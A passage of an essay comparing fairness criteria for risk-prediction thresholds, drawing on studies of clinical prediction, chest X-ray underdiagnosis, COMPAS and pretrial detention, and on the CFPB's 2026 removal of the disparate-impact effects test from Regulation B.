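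Pfohl and colleagues tried several other methods, including some designed to help the worst-served group. None gave any group more net benefit than an ordinary model whose threshold they had corrected for calibration errors. This is good evidence for minimising weighted errors in preventive care, and it agrees with the diabetes example, in which equal rates harmed patients in both groups on average.

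The result assumes that hospitals record outcomes equally well for every group, that doctors can treat everyone above the threshold, and that patients with the same risk gain equally from treatment. The last assumption may be false even when the risk scores are perfect. *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* (2023) therefore compares people by expected benefit instead of risk. Its criterion, "benefit fairness", requires that people who would gain equally from a treatment receive it at the same rate, whatever their group. If there is enough treatment for everyone, treating each person who is expected to benefit meets this criterion. The paper also considers cases in which the benefit reflects discrimination, as it might if one group could not afford follow-up care.

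If treatment is scarce, treating one patient can mean not treating another, much as with college places. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) found that helping the most deprived group reduced the overall benefit only when resources were very limited.

### Missed illnesses in chest X-rays

Chest X-ray models are a harder case, because hospitals may use them to decide which patients a doctor sees first. Patients the model wrongly labels healthy have to wait, and every false alarm can delay another patient.

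In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained models to detect illness in chest X-rays, using more than 700,000 images. At a Boston hospital, the model missed illness more often in patients who were female, under 20, black, Hispanic or on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. These errors are false negatives if a positive is an ill patient, but they call them false positives because their positive class is "no finding".

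Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, found similar gaps in CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays and doctors' reports on them. For three findings, the model was about as accurate as three radiologists, but its gaps between groups were wider than theirs. This comparison used only 666 images, of which about 36 came from black patients if the racial mix matched that of the full dataset. The evidence on sex is stronger. In a Spanish dataset of 39,053 images, the gap between women and men exceeded 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 findings.

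Patients whose illness the model missed have good reason to complain, but a gap in miss rates between groups does not show what went wrong. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that a "no finding" result was often more reliable for women than for men, and for younger patients than for older ones. A smaller share of the younger patients were ill, so a smaller share of those the model called healthy were ill, even though it missed a larger share of the ill patients in that group. The COMPAS dispute had the same structure. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues still want equal miss rates, because patients from a healthier group are otherwise at a disadvantage when they do fall ill. Someone who favours minimising weighted errors would reply that two patients with the same chance of being ill should wait equally long, whatever their ages.

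Nobody in these studies chose the threshold for its consequences, although that reply assumes somebody did. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues maximised the F1 score, a general measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. Yang and colleagues maximised Youden's J, which is 1 − FNR − FPR. Maximising J minimises the sum of the false negative and false positive rates, which weights a missed case (1 − π)/π times as heavily as a false alarm, where π is the proportion of patients who have the illness. The ratio is 19 for an illness that 5 percent of patients have and 1 for an illness that half of them have, however dangerous either illness is.

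In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested whether such gaps come from the model's ranking of patients or from the threshold. They built 117 models for 13 findings and set each threshold so that the model caught 80 percent of cases in a validation sample. At both hospitals that recorded race, there were no statistically significant racial differences in how well the models ranked patients. But false alarm rates differed significantly by race in 107 models at the first hospital and 54 at the second. The typical gap between the highest and lowest group was 12 false alarms per 100 images without the finding at the first hospital and 6 at the second.

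Racial differences in missed cases were not significant at either hospital, but this does not show that the rates were equal. Among patients under 40 at the Boston hospital, the median miss rate was 50 percent for Hispanic patients and 30 percent for white patients, while the median false alarm rates were 13 and 28 percent, respectively. When Lotfinia and colleagues combined data from different hospitals, the differences in missed cases became significant in 70 models. Some apparent racial gaps may therefore be due to differences between hospitals.

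They also showed how easily a study can find a racial gap in missed cases where none exists. They shuffled the recorded races among patients, so that any remaining differences were due to chance. A test that treated several images of one patient as independent still found a significant difference in missed cases about a fifth of the time.

Groups with fewer false alarms often had more missed cases, as happens when one group tends to get lower scores. A hospital could narrow the gap in missed cases by changing thresholds, without building a new model. The case for doing so depends on whether a given score means the same risk in each group, which the study did not test. If Hispanic patients get lower scores than white patients who are equally likely to be ill, supporters of equal false negative rates and supporters of minimising weighted errors should both want to correct this. But the same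 pattern would appear with accurate risk scores and a single threshold if fewer Hispanic patients had the illness.

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more cases but produces more flags to review. In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) lowered the thresholds for rare findings to reduce misses in the worst-served groups, while requiring at least 5 percent of flags to be correct. In a Vietnamese dataset, the average miss rate fell from 47 to 27 percent, but flags rose from 4.9 to 38.9 per 100 X-rays. At least 35 of those 38.9 flags were false alarms, because the test set contained 3.7 rare findings per 100 X-rays. When they required 10 percent of flags to be correct, the model raised 18.2 flags per 100 X-rays and the average miss rate was 31 percent.

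Pham and colleagues call the choice between these settings a matter of clinical policy. Requiring equal false negative rates would not determine which to choose, because missing 47 percent of cases in every group would satisfy the constraint, and so would missing 27 percent.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* applied another standard, comparing an AI system with the first human reader within each group of women. It found no notable differences, although the result was uncertain for groups with few cancers. Among women of mixed ethnicity, the AI's detection rate was 4.8 percentage points lower than the reader's, with a margin of error from 16 points lower to no difference. A hospital might reasonably require a new tool to be at least as good as its current readers for every group, but a tool could pass this test while preserving any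 gaps between groups in those readers' results.

Minimising weighted errors suits most medical decisions better than equalising false negative rates, because patients bear both errors and doctors can ask them how they weigh the two. A gap between groups in the rate of missed illness is still a good reason to check each group's labels, calibration and prediction quality.

### Pretrial release and parole

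If reoffending is the positive outcome, a false negative is a released defendant who commits another crime. The mistake harms the victim of that crime and benefits the defendant, at least until the next arrest. A false positive is a defendant who is jailed but would not have reoffended, and this is the mistake that defendants complain about.

The risk to potential victims depends on how many people who will reoffend a court releases near them, not on the false negative rate. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than of white ones, but it missed more black reoffenders in total (532, compared with 461). The lower rate therefore doesn't show that COMPAS protected the neighbours of black defendants better.

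A requirement of equal false positive rates, which is the equal-FNR constraint with the labels swapped, therefore serves defendants better. But a court also has to decide how many wrongful detentions to accept, and there is little agreement on that. Wu and colleagues call the balance vague and hard to strike, since failing to prosecute a suspect may endanger the public, while prosecuting too many wastes resources and stigmatises communities.

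If a court applied Blackstone's ten-to-one preference for letting the guilty escape, it would give detaining someone who would not reoffend ten times the weight of releasing someone who would. It would then detain only defendants with at least a 10/11, or 91 percent, chance of reoffending. Only about 60 percent of defendants with higher-risk COMPAS scores reoffended, so the court would detain hardly anyone. The 25 percent threshold that Corbett-Davies and Goel discuss implies that releasing someone who would reoffend has three times the weight of detaining someone who would not, which is 30 times its relative weight under Blackstone's ratio.

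Blackstone was writing about punishment for past crimes. Weeks in jail before a trial usually do less harm than a long sentence, and detention may save a future victim, so a lower threshold for detention is easier to defend. On the other hand, no court has yet convicted the defendant. People might depart from Blackstone's ratio for these reasons, but the reasons don't determine what ratio should replace it.

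Detention may also cause crime. Zhang's *Affirmative Algorithms* cites a 2013 study in which low- and moderate-risk defendants held for even a few days had higher rates of later criminal activity. A 2018 study found more rearrests among defendants who spent at least three days in jail, even after controlling for initial risk. If jail causes this difference, later crime offsets part of the crime that detention prevents. Suppose a court would otherwise detain anyone with at least a 25 percent risk, and detention raises the chance of a later crime by 5 percentage points. The threshold should then be 30 percent.

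Zhang also argues that pretrial detention can be especially damaging in black communities, because in an unjust society it can deprive people of basic capabilities they need to live as equals. Zhang would therefore lower black defendants' risk scores, which amounts to giving wrongful detention more weight for them than for white defendants. If a missed violent offender counts as 3, and a wrongful detention counts as 1 for a white defendant and 1.5 for a black defendant, the risk thresholds for detention are 25 percent for white defendants and 33 percent for black defendants. Zhang does not consider equal accuracy necessary or sufficient for fairness, so the error rates need not match. But some of the additional crimes committed by released defendants may harm people in the same communities, and a court would have to count those losses too.

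Parole differs from pretrial detention because a court has already convicted the prisoner, so refusing parole continues a sentence rather than jailing someone whom the law presumes innocent. This makes Blackstone's ratio less relevant and may justify a lower weight on a mistaken refusal. But a prisoner who would not reoffend can still lose years of freedom, and a false negative still harms somebody outside the prison.

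Neither formulation is sufficient in criminal justice. Minimising weighted errors requires a ratio between the weights on false negatives and false positives, and reasonable people disagree widely about what it should be. A court that equalises false positive rates still needs this ratio to choose the shared rate. The constraint can address the complaint that wrongful detention falls more heavily on one group, but meeting it in Broward County would have meant more violent crime and the detention of lower-risk white defendants.

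### What American law allows

Equal false negative rates usually require different thresholds for different groups, which American law may treat as disparate treatment. But from 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, also gave lenders a reason to look for unequal results. Its "effects test" meant that a lender could be liable for disparate impact if an apparently neutral practice disproportionately harmed a protected group. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test in a final rule published on April 22, 2026, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) explains. The rule's effective date was July 21.

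NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a critical account from a consumer advocacy group, links the change to Executive Order 14281 of April 23, 2025. The order directs federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulation and enforcement. The CFPB had changed its practice before the new rule took effect. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau told Congress in spring 2026 that it was now looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

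According to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*, the CFPB argues that the Act lacks the language about effects that supports disparate-impact claims under other statutes, and that regulators originally relied only on its legislative history. NCLC objects that the CFPB is rejecting 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators. Brad Lipton, a former senior CFPB official, told Bloomberg Government that the rule invites large companies to discriminate by race, and hoped courts would reject it. Greenberg Traurig says it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading.

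Disparate-impact claims remain possible under other laws. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), the Fair Housing Act still covers many mortgages and the rule does not change state laws. The article forecasts the rule's largest effects in credit cards, car finance, personal loans and some small-business lending.

The new rule also restricts special purpose credit programmes, which let lenders openly favour disadvantaged groups. According to Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*, the rule prohibits or limits programmes that select customers by race, sex or religion.

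A lender could cite the effects test as a reason for reducing a gap in false negative rates, though the test did not require equal rates. Under the new rule, that justification is weaker for most credit other than mortgages, and group-specific thresholds remain open to challenge as disparate treatment. A lender takes less legal risk if it improves its data or lowers the threshold for everyone. In the invented loan table, lowering the common threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 would narrow the gap from 25 to 10 percentage points and still treat applicants with the same score alike, but it would add 230 defaults.
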